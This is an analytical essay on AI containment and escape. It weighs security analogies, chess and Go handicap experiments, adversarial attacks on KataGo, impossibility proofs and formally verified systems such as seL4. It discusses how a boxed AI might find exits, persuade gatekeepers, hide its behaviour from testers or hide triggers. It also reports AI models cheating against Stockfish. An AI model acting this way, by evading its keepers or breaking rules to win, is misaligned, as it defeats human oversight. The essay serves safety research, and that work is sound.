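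Spectre only let a program read data. To escape, a contained system would still have to read something useful, such as a password, and have somewhere to use it. If the computer held no secrets and had no connection to anything else, Spectre alone would not get the system out.

Spectre is famous because it was so severe, and papers about components that turn out to be secure rarely become famous. We therefore can't use Spectre and the evolved radio to estimate how often containment systems have escape routes that experts haven't listed. The two examples do show that such routes can exist.

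### Is there anyone on the other side?

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher who thinks Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic, doubts that lessons from security apply to AI at all. He points out that most fields aren't like security, and that machine learning is unusually forgiving. You can often swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, or double its size, and it will still work, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic procedure will probably ruin it.

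Pope's main argument is that security specialists face opponents who adapt, while people who train an AI don't. Suppose a filter blocks 99 out of every 100 kinds of attack. Attackers will soon learn which kind gets through and use only that one, and the filter will then block almost nothing. Now suppose a method of training gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time. The training process doesn't adapt to find the remaining 1 per cent of cases, so the method keeps working. Pope also observed in 2023 that ChatGPT's users tried to break its rules, but ChatGPT itself didn't.

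One critic replied that security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back". Pope agreed. He said that training doesn't think back but a misaligned AI would, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate.

This concession limits how far Pope's objection counts against the escape prediction. If he is right about training, misaligned systems will be rarer, so the first premise, that the system has a goal that escaping would serve, is less likely to be true. But the prediction is about systems that do have such a goal. Even if training goes well 99 times out of 100, people would want the box to hold the hundredth system, which by Pope's own account would be an adversary.

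Yudkowsky and Pope would both rather prevent a hostile AI from arising than contain one, and they disagree mainly about how hard that is. The professional in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that if an AI would hurt you as soon as it became powerful enough, you should build a different AI instead of trying to block everything it might do. A box around a hostile superintelligence is like a protected file full of passwords, because both are safe only if nobody finds a way in or out. An AI that isn't looking for an exit would be more like a file that contains only hashes. Arbital likewise says that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this a large "if".

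### "Proof of concept, or go away"

Some people think proponents have misunderstood security culture. Hackers expect anyone who claims to have found a flaw to produce a proof of concept (a working demonstration) or leave, a rule known as "POC or GTFO". The LessWrong essay *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends more of this attitude in debates about AI.

The essay argues that vague warnings get too much credit because nobody notices when a company isn't attacked. If you warn that everything is insecure, people will remember only the times you were right. Newcomers to hacking also keep devising attacks that "almost" work. These attacks fail because engineers anticipated them, often through small technical details that the newcomer has never heard of. The essay compares these imagined attacks to a chess player's "ghosts", which are threats he worries about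 that aren't on the board.

It illustrates the harm vagueness can do with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s. A security researcher warns a programmer that the language he is using makes it easy to corrupt a computer's memory by accident, and that an attacker could exploit this. The researcher knows about such flaws only because he once heard somebody describe them at a party, and when the programmer asks what an attack would look like, he guesses. They agree on a defence against the attack he guessed, but no such attack was possible, and years later the real flaw brings down most of the internet. The researcher was right that there was a flaw, but his warning didn't help the programmer fix it.

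Builders could make the same complaint about the escape prediction, because they can't tell what to change if they know only that their box has an exit. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They expected evidence, but they say the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies.

In the essay's second version of the story, the researcher spends eight weeks producing a working demonstration, and the programmer blocks the attack he has seen. Another attacker later gets round the defence, and the internet goes down anyway. The essay presents this ending as better because both people at least understood the problem better, but adds that a real solution would have changed the language or its tools so that programs couldn't corrupt memory at all. Asking only for demonstrations can lead to what Yudkowsky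 calls ordinary paranoia, the habit of fixing each attack as it appears.

Security specialists sometimes act on a threat before anyone has demonstrated an attack. The OpenBSD project, which makes an operating system designed for security, treats every crash as a security flaw, however exotic. Cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on codes that could resist quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the threat was a quantum computer factoring 15. But these examples support the escape prediction less than they seem to, because the crashes were real faults in a particular program, and the cryptographers had a mathematical proof that a large quantum computer could factor big numbers quickly. They knew how the attack would work before anyone had a machine that could carry it out.

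A better defence of the prediction distinguishes two claims. If I say that your program has a particular flaw, you can reasonably ask me to demonstrate it. But if you say you are 99.99999 per cent sure that it has no serious flaws, you are the one making the bold claim. I can reply, without naming a flaw, that you are far too confident, because so many people have said the same about their software and been wrong.

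That defence works well against builders who are nearly certain the box will hold, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that the AI will escape. Proponents can cite software's security record as evidence about the parts of the box that are software, but they need another argument for their confidence that the AI would find a flaw that lets it get all the way out.

It would also be unwise to demand the most direct demonstration, a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, which one reader of the essay said he wouldn't want to see. People who work on preventing man-made epidemics have a similar problem. In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, jefftk wishes they could use the open norms of computer security but thinks their greater caution is about right, because their field has different constraints. A software company can usually fix a flaw after a researcher publishes it,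 but nobody can do the same for the human body. For AI, the reader suggested the milder rule that you should demonstrate the danger or admit you're unsure. Under that rule, a proponent could still say that an escape is likely, but not that it is certain.

### Weak systems and weak attackers

Online banking works nearly all the time, although banks use software that surely has flaws. The simplest explanation is that attackers are limited. A criminal has to find a flaw, work out how to use it, and get away with the money. If he doesn't expect to gain enough to make this worthwhile, he won't bother, and the flaw may survive for years without doing any harm.

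Suppose a bank's systems have forty flaws, and exploiting any one of them takes \$50,000 of expert labour and yields \$10,000. The bank may go ten years without a theft. If new tools reduce the labour to \$500, all forty flaws become worth exploiting at once, even though the bank hasn't changed. The ten years without a theft were evidence about the attackers the bank faced, but little evidence of how many flaws it had.

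*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, another LessWrong essay, applies this to AI developers who plan to fix problems as they notice them. It argues that anyone who patches a flaw and then relaxes must believe that a much more powerful system will never search for similar flaws. The plan works for most technology because the opponents remain about as capable as humans. An AI that keeps improving could become a stronger opponent while the defences stay the same.

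A commenter on the essay described several ways this might never happen. AI could make people and their tools more capable as fast as AI itself improves, so that no system is ever far ahead of the people containing it. Or people could solve the problem for systems slightly smarter than themselves, and those systems could help secure the next ones. The same tools that reduce an attacker's costs to \$500 might also let the bank find and fix its forty flaws first. These replies depend on keeping the capability gap small, so they don't help anyone who has to contain a system that is already far ahead.

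Another difference, which favours the AI's operators, is that hackers can usually fail in private. Kocher and colleagues could experiment on their own processors for as long as they liked, and the program that evolved the radio could discard bad circuits without consequence. A contained AI has to carry out at least some of its search on a computer that its operators are watching, and a single failed attempt might lead them to shut it down. Monitoring wouldn't help much if the AI could work out the whole route by reasoning alone, but the discoveries of Spectre and the radio both depended on experiments on real hardware.

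People trying to contain an AI lack another advantage that banks have, which is that attackers can choose an easier target. A burglar who finds one house too well protected can rob the house next door, so most people only need to be a harder target than their neighbours. An AI trying to escape has only its own containment to defeat, and it will keep trying for as long as the attempt seems worth the risk.

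## How reliably does the smarter side win?

Experience with software suggests that a box will have flaws. Proponents are confident that a superintelligence would find one and get out, and they point to contests that the more skilful side nearly always wins. Their usual example is chess, which has a formula for how often the stronger player wins.

### What a rating lead is worth

A chess player's Elo rating rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. If your rating is $D$ points above your opponent's, your expected score in a game is

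$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a 400-point lead the exponent is $-1$, so $E$ is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. With an 800-point lead it is 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten.

A large rating gap therefore makes the stronger player almost certain to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger titotal calculated the odds of an amateur rated about 1,100, roughly titotal's own level, beating the chess engine Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549. The formula gives the amateur one chance in 1.3 million, but titotal suspected that the real chance was even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

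An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. A draw would be good enough for the people containing an AI, because the system would still be inside. If most escape attempts end this way, even a much stronger system can rarely escape.

Elo ratings also come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces. A contained AI starts with far less than its keepers, who control its power supply and connections and can switch it off.

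### Playing without a queen

Chess players have long made uneven games interesting by removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the start, which they call giving odds. titotal played the full-strength Stockfish engine this way on the website Lichess to find out how many pieces it would have to give up before an amateur could beat it. The last column below uses the Elo formula to show what rating a player would need to get the same score against Stockfish without odds.

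| Stockfish's missing pieces | titotal's results | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 loss in 10 games | about 3,900 |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games | about 3,550 |
| Rook | 1 win in about 50 games | about 2,900 |
| Knight | Lost every game | too low to estimate |

titotal puts the rook figure a little lower, at 2,750. An extra queen raised a one-in-a-million chance to about nine in ten, more than cancelling a gap of nearly 2,500 points.

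titotal's method was to avoid bad mistakes and swap pieces whenever possible. By the usual way of counting, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a knight or bishop 3, titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30. Once both sides had swapped all their knights and bishops, titotal had 27 to 18. The lead had grown from 30 to 50 per cent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

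An extra rook should have helped titotal nearly as much as two extra bishops, but a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. An off switch that takes an hour to reach could likewise lose much of its value before an AI's keepers can use it.

The value of a handicap also depends on the skill of the player who receives it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an International Master, the title below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake.

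titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity's position against a superintelligence to an amateur's against a grandmaster, and thought there was little point in discussing the details of a fight you can't expect to win. titotal replied that the same reasoning would make it obvious that Stockfish wins without its queen, which it didn't.

### An engine that expects mistakes

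On the discussion page *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, several readers pointed out that Stockfish is badly suited to this test because it chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. A strong human who had given up a queen would complicate the position and set traps, since a weaker player will probably fall into one. Stockfish avoids setting traps that a perfect opponent would see through, so it fails to exploit an amateur's weaknesses. Some of the readers predicted that an engine trained on human mistakes would do much better.

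The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another engine, trained versions of it to play with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match in which one of these versions started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) explained that the program looks for the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest, and avoids swapping pieces. This makes the plan that worked for titotal harder to carry out against it.

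Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026) reports a contest in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, had offered \$300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 games of blitz, in which each side has about three minutes for the whole game. Strong players played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the prize, by 20 points to 14. The next best challenger lost 32–25. Although players started each game in a position that would normally be trivial to win, they needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the program.

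One critic in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* objected that blitz proves nothing because everyone makes silly errors at that speed. A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 partly answers this. The human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and they earned prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine started 31 games without a rook and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, while playing at blitz speed and handling up to 12 games at once. Its opponents' average rating was 2,166. Few of them lost through an obvious blunder, and those who won played almost perfectly.

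But the critic had a point, because Leela at rook odds performed like a player rated about 2,900 in blitz and only about 2,300 in slow games. More time to think helped the humans by about 600 points. Keepers who can spend a day on each of a system's messages have the same kind of advantage.

From these games Kaufman estimated how strong a person must be to break even in slow chess. If Leela's strength on equal terms is about the same as the figure for Stockfish, each handicap cancels roughly the following gap:

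| Handicap | Human rating for an even score | Gap it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2,600 | 950 |
| Rook | 2,400 | 1,150 |
| Two knights | 2,000 | 1,550 |

These numbers are rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. In blitz, a person needs to be close to International Master level to break even against Leela when it starts without a queen. An amateur like titotal would be far below that level, but titotal easily beat Stockfish with the same advantage.

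titotal's general point survives. Some handicap is too large for any skill to overcome, and in chess a bare king is the clearest case. But Stockfish gave a very misleading idea of where that limit lies. The rules and the missing piece were the same for both engines, and Leela did so much better mainly because it had learned how people go wrong. The builders of a box could make the same mistake if they measured its strength against an AI that wasn't trying to exploit them in particular.

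### How a weak player can beat the best Go program

In the board game Go, the stronger side has lost even without a handicap. KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position.

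The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. This worked only when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked the trick and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour a move on good home equipment, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before.

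Most amateur Go players can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of their games, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. This couldn't happen if a single number described each player's strength. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 97 per cent against KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it, and so should beat amateurs even more reliably than KataGo does.

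KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. The original adversary soon won almost nothing, but after further training it was winning 47 per cent again against a KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- They attacked a KataGo network from December 2023, which had more than twice as much of this special training. A new adversary won 65 per cent of its games at about 4,000 positions a move. That fell to 27 per cent when KataGo examined sixteen times as many, as *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports. A different adversary used a trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and won 91 per cent against a KataGo that searched less.
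- They let an attacker and a defender take turns improving for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the attacks it had seen. A fresh adversary still won 81 per cent against it at a moderate search level, after using less than 5 per cent of the computing power that went into the defender.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design. It fell for the ring trick too.

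The defences did make attacks less reliable and more resource-intensive. Wang and colleagues think that enough of this training might eventually make attacks infeasible, but nobody has shown that it would.

People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. So a system can be far better than everyone on average and still have a weakness that a beginner would avoid. A superintelligence could have such weaknesses, and its keepers might find one and use it to stop an escape. They would have the Go researchers' main advantage, since they could run copies of the system and study how it responds. But KataGo kept playing the same way however often it lost, while a system that knew its keepers were testing it might hide how it would behave in a real escape attempt.

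The Go results also give a reason to doubt that the keepers would win, even though they may be the stronger side at first. A monitoring program could be excellent at spotting trouble in general but miss one odd pattern, and a system much weaker than a superintelligence might find that pattern.

### Chaos, cats and emus

Some critics think that intelligence itself runs into limits, because there are things no mind can predict. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If your measurements are off by $\delta$ and the error grows at a rate $\lambda$, your forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $\Delta$, which happens after a time

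$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

The length of a useful forecast of a chaotic system grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements help very little. If the error doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days, and the next 20 days require another thousandfold improvement. A superintelligence would have the same limit. If a gatekeeper's choices depend on chaotic processes in the brain, no amount of thought would let a system foresee exactly what that person will do next month. Researchers don't yet know how chaotic the brain as a whole is.

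A boxed system would also be short of information. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human experts and finds that people develop reliable judgement only in fields with stable patterns and quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters have both, but experts making long-term political forecasts don't, and they did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. A system that gets one short reply a day from its keepers would have few chances to learn what works on them.

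The same paper argues that these limits are real but that humans may be nowhere near them. It cites a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether Greece would leave the EU. The best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. If people differ this much, it is probably possible to forecast better than the best of them.

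An agent can also succeed without long forecasts if it can adjust as it goes. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after ten bounces, but keeps it in play by reacting to each one. Adjusting requires seeing what happens, though, and an AI's keepers can limit how much it sees. A system that answers one question and then has its memory erased can't adjust to the results of its answer.

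Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made a less mathematical objection in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could know everything about cats and still fail, because he couldn't pick the cat up and the cat wouldn't listen to reason. Cegłowski also cited the Australian army's 1932 campaign against emus. The soldiers had machine guns, but the birds scattered into the countryside and most survived.

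The cat is a good comparison in that a boxed system, like Hawking, can't use force and has to get its way through communication. But a gatekeeper understands language, which makes them easier to persuade than a cat. In the AI-box role-plays, six gatekeepers gave in to people who could only send them text. The emu example shows that superior intelligence and firepower can fail when the stronger side doesn't care enough to keep going. A country that badly needed to get rid of the emus would have tried other methods. Both examples count against the idea that intelligence always wins, but they are weak evidence about an opponent that is determined and can talk to you.

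### Options that aren't on the board

People usually reply to these contests that the world offers far more options than a board does. One reader of titotal's experiment compared human skill at "the game of Real Life" to that of a four-year-old playing a third game of chess and forgetting half the rules. If that is right, humans could be outplayed by a wide margin, and even a modest lead in intelligence could matter more than a queen does in chess.

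Another reader thought titotal had assumed the wrong kind of contest. titotal had pictured a hostile AI discovered early and facing the world's armies, and had remarked that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your servers. The reader answered that a clever side with few resources would avoid that fight. It would hide, make allies and build up strength, as a sensible human in its position would. A chess player who starts without a queen can't delay the game to make up the disadvantage.

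An AI may also ignore the rules of the contest. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had several AI models play chess against Stockfish. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, cheated to win. A model that has no chance under the rules may still win by breaking them, so an AI may be able to escape containment even if none of the actions its builder permits would let it out.

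These replies are stronger when applied to titotal's imagined war than to a tightly contained AI. A system can wait and gather resources only if its keepers leave it running and give it something to gather. No gap in ability is enough if the handicap removes every route to a win, though some readers suggest that a large enough gap could outweigh any handicap. Leela's games show that people are bad at judging when a handicap has reached that point. According to the odds project's developers, nobody expected at the start that an engine playing without a rook would comfortably beat grandmasters.

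### Gap, handicap, richness and tries

You can treat containment as a handicap match, with the box as the handicap, by replacing $D$ with the skill gap minus the handicap. Suppose, for illustration, that a system leads its keepers by 2,000 points at the skills that matter for escape. If the box is worth 1,000 points to the keepers, the system's expected score is 0.997. If the box is worth 3,000, it is 0.003. Someone who knows the gap exactly but thinks these two handicaps are equally likely should say 0.5. The curve is so steep that you can confidently predict almost any match once you know whether the gap or the handicap is larger by several hundred points, but very few before then.

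Nobody has such numbers for containment. A superintelligence would by definition be much smarter than its keepers, but intelligence isn't a measure of skill at escaping, and the Go results show that a rating earned in ordinary play can be a poor predictor against an unusual opponent. The handicap imposed by containment is even less certain. Chess players have tested the handicap of a missing rook in tens of thousands of games, but people would have to judge how much a box handicaps a superintelligence before seeing one try to escape.

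Operators have more control over how many options the AI has. titotal did better against Stockfish by trading pieces until the engine had few options left. Operators similarly limit an AI's options when they accept only answers they can check, and expand them when they connect it to the internet. The more options they give it, the more apt the comparison with chess becomes.

Repeated attempts help the side that needs to succeed only once, which in containment is the AI. ArnieChipmunk, a titled player who writes about chess on Lichess, beat Leela at rook odds after almost a hundred failures. Suppose an AI were 400 Elo points weaker than its keepers and every escape attempt counted as a win or a loss. It would have a 9 per cent chance of escaping on each attempt, and about a 61 per cent chance of escaping at least once in ten independent attempts. That assumes its keepers don't notice a failed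 attempt and shut it down.

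## Can mathematics show that a box holds, or that no box can?

A mathematical proof might settle whether an AI can escape a particular box, while records of past contests can only make an escape seem more or less likely. Some computer scientists claim to have proved that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, and others hope to prove that a carefully built system can't get out.

### From the halting problem to a harm checker

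A program that counts up from 1 and stops at 10 will halt, while one that counts up with no stopping rule will run forever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can always work out, in a finite time, whether any program will halt on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, you could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will halt and then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure can't always work.

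Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this to AI. They imagine a function $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, which takes a program $R$ and its input $D$ (the state of the world) and returns "true" if running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans. A control system could then run only the programs that pass. They prove that nobody can write such a function:

1. Suppose somebody has written a version of Harm that is always right.
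2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then does something that harms humans.
3. Running $T$ harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm does harm only if $T$ finishes.
4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. The result is "true" if $T$ halts on $I$ and "false" if it doesn't.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every $T$ and $I$, which Turing proved impossible. So no version of Harm is always right.

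"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" applies the result to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program, and concludes that containment is "incomputable". The Max Planck Society announced this conclusion under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

### What the theorem leaves open

The headline overstates the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A computer buried in concrete would fail this test because the concrete blocks its harmless actions too. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect method for sorting harmful programs from harmless ones, but it doesn't rule out a closed box. You could build a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless. It would reject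 many harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one.

The proof also assumes that the program has at least one operation that harms humans. In a box, that operation would be an exit or would need one. Because the theorem assumes an exit, it can't be evidence for the second premise of the escape argument, that an exit exists.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made a more general objection. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks powerful AI can't be contained, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

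Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, replying that people can verify only very restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. CSER answered that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs, just as a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program but chooses the ones that serve their purposes. I think CSER is right about the logic, but it shows only that a proof isn't ruled out. CSER accepts that the consequences of running a complex program may still be unpredictable in practice.

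The Busy Beaver puzzle illustrates both points. The goal is to find the most steps that a Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) with $n$ internal states can take before it halts, if it starts with a blank tape. No general procedure gives the answer for every $n$. When Alfonseca and colleagues used this example, the answer for five states was unknown because nobody could prove that about 40 of the machines would run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled it by deciding whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and a computer checked the whole proof. The answer is 47,176,870 steps. But this was the first new value in over 40 years, and by 2021 people knew of a six-state machine that halts after more than $10^{36534}$ steps. An AI system is far more complicated than a five- or six-state machine.

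Operators can also limit what a program does without predicting its behavior. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. A second program then inspects the answer and, if it fails, replaces it with a harmless default. The halting problem no longer matters, because every run ends. Developers already cap the length of a language model's answers, but if they run the model in a loop to make an agent, they need to limit the loop as well.

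Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is writing the judge. That is a serious problem if the system is strongly uncontainable, because the people who write the judge wouldn't recognise a dangerous answer even if they saw one. A judge that accepts only a few kinds of answer, each known to be safe, avoids this problem but makes the system less useful.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a different doubt about the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every property of a program's outputs that some programs have and others lack. Fox argues that containment isn't such a property, because it also depends on how the program computes. A program could write a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it, then erase it and give a harmless answer. Fox still expects containment to be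 undecidable, partly because Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of his five role-plays. Those role-plays are evidence about gatekeepers, but they have no bearing on whether an algorithm could decide containment.

Fox's example also shows a gap between the proof and real machines. Step 3 assumes that running $T$ is harmless because a Turing machine is isolated from the world. Real computers aren't perfectly isolated, as Spectre and the circuits that picked up radio signals showed.

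### Unpredictable actions inside a predictable limit

Yampolskiy's own impossibility result is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. In his proof, he extends the point about Deep Blue's programmers to every kind of decision, arguing that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence would be as smart as it is.

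At most, this can show that you will fail to predict some of the AI's decisions. It doesn't show which ones, or that any of them matter. A guard can be confident that a prisoner will be in his cell at noon without being able to predict where in the cell he will be sitting.

The prediction that an AI will escape and the builders' prediction that the box will hold are both about outcomes. Yampolskiy accepts that outcomes can be predictable when actions aren't. He cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted on a large scale even though nobody can work out their details without simulating every step. His unpredictability result therefore doesn't favour either prediction. His conclusion that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible also requires the premise that some action nobody predicted could do serious harm.

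### What a proof about software guarantees

The best-known attempt to prove that software keeps programs apart is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4's developers specified exactly what the kernel should do, then proved that its code does this and nothing else. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

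They also proved that, on supported systems, a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information without authorisation. These proofs cover every possible input, including those no tester would think of, so an attacker's intelligence makes no difference to that part of the box.

The proofs have a good record. seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years nobody has found a case where the verified code, about 10,000 lines, departs from its specification. Over the same period they found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

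seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which these guarantees depend. On ARM processors, about 340 lines of low-level code must be correct, as must about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware has to work as specified, and nobody may have tampered with it. Devices that can write directly to memory must behave properly. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the developers' model of the hardware, and they say openly that the model is incomplete. In particular, it leaves out timing, which is what Spectre exploited. On a vulnerable processor, a program might therefore read another program's secrets without contradicting anything the developers had proved. They write that even with a proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

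The guarantees also depend on the people who set up the system. If they give the AI permission to change the monitoring program's data, the kernel will correctly allow it. The kernel's developers offer a tool that provably sets up the permissions a designer has described, but the designer still has to describe the right ones. If the AI has permission to send messages to an operator, the kernel will deliver them, regardless of what the AI persuades the operator to do.

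### Guaranteed safety for a whole AI system

Some researchers want to extend this approach from a kernel to the AI itself and the machines it could affect. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a safety specification.

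Mathematical proof would be useful when an AI is much more capable than the people overseeing it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for one widely used proof system takes only about 300 lines of code. A superintelligence could write a program and a proof too long for any person to follow, and a simple checker could still confirm each step of the proof. Nobody would have to trust the superintelligence, because its intelligence wouldn't enable it to prove something false.

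The proposal requires large changes to how people build AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the final programs would generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Other AI systems would have to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

They also argue that, because real computers have a finite number of states, any safety property that can't be proved can be violated, and that a powerful AI may well find a way to do it. This is true in principle, given a complete description of the computer, because a list of all its reachable states would either include a violation or amount to a proof that there isn't one. But the list would be far too long to check. A proof may exist that nobody has found, so a box without a known proof doesn't necessarily have an exit.

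In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a broader family of such proposals, each with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. They argue that testing can't give the same assurance. For example, someone could use cryptography to hide a trigger in an AI model, making the trigger very hard to find without knowing what it is. Tests that found no trigger would then be almost no evidence that the model didn't have one.

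An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that a plan is safe for $n$ steps. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

For a thousand steps, this is 99.9 per cent if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand. The proof doesn't determine $\epsilon$, so people have to estimate it, which presents the same difficulty as estimating the chance of an exit nobody has listed.

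They also reply that an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world can be modelled accurately enough, in which case a good enough world model is possible. I don't find this convincing. An AI needs to understand only one route well enough to use it, while the verifier's model has to cover every route. The AI might also adjust its plan as it goes, or have a model that no human could check.

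Their last reply is better. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing everything a person might do, rather than predicting what the person will do, and proving that the system is safe in every case. For a gatekeeper with a release button, the list has to include pressing it, so the proof fails until the builders remove the button. Removing it would improve the box, which would no longer depend on anyone's willpower. But if the operators read the system's designs and build them, the list includes building anything the system could describe, and nobody could prove all of that safe. The builders could get a proof by limiting the system's answers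 to a few harmless kinds.

Tegmark and Omohundro were counting on rapid progress in computer-checked proofs, and the 2025 Busy Beaver result is an impressive example of such a proof. But it did not require modeling hardware, operators or the outside world, which is the hard part of proving that a box will hold.

### Where an unnamed exit could still be

Once builders have a sound proof, a critic who accepts it can no longer suggest that the AI might find an input that breaks the verified code. The critic has to argue that one of the assumptions is false or that the specification permits something dangerous. The critic still doesn't have to say how the AI would escape, but there are fewer possible routes, and the builders know where to look for them. For example, they can replace a processor that leaks information through timing or remove a device that writes directly to memory.

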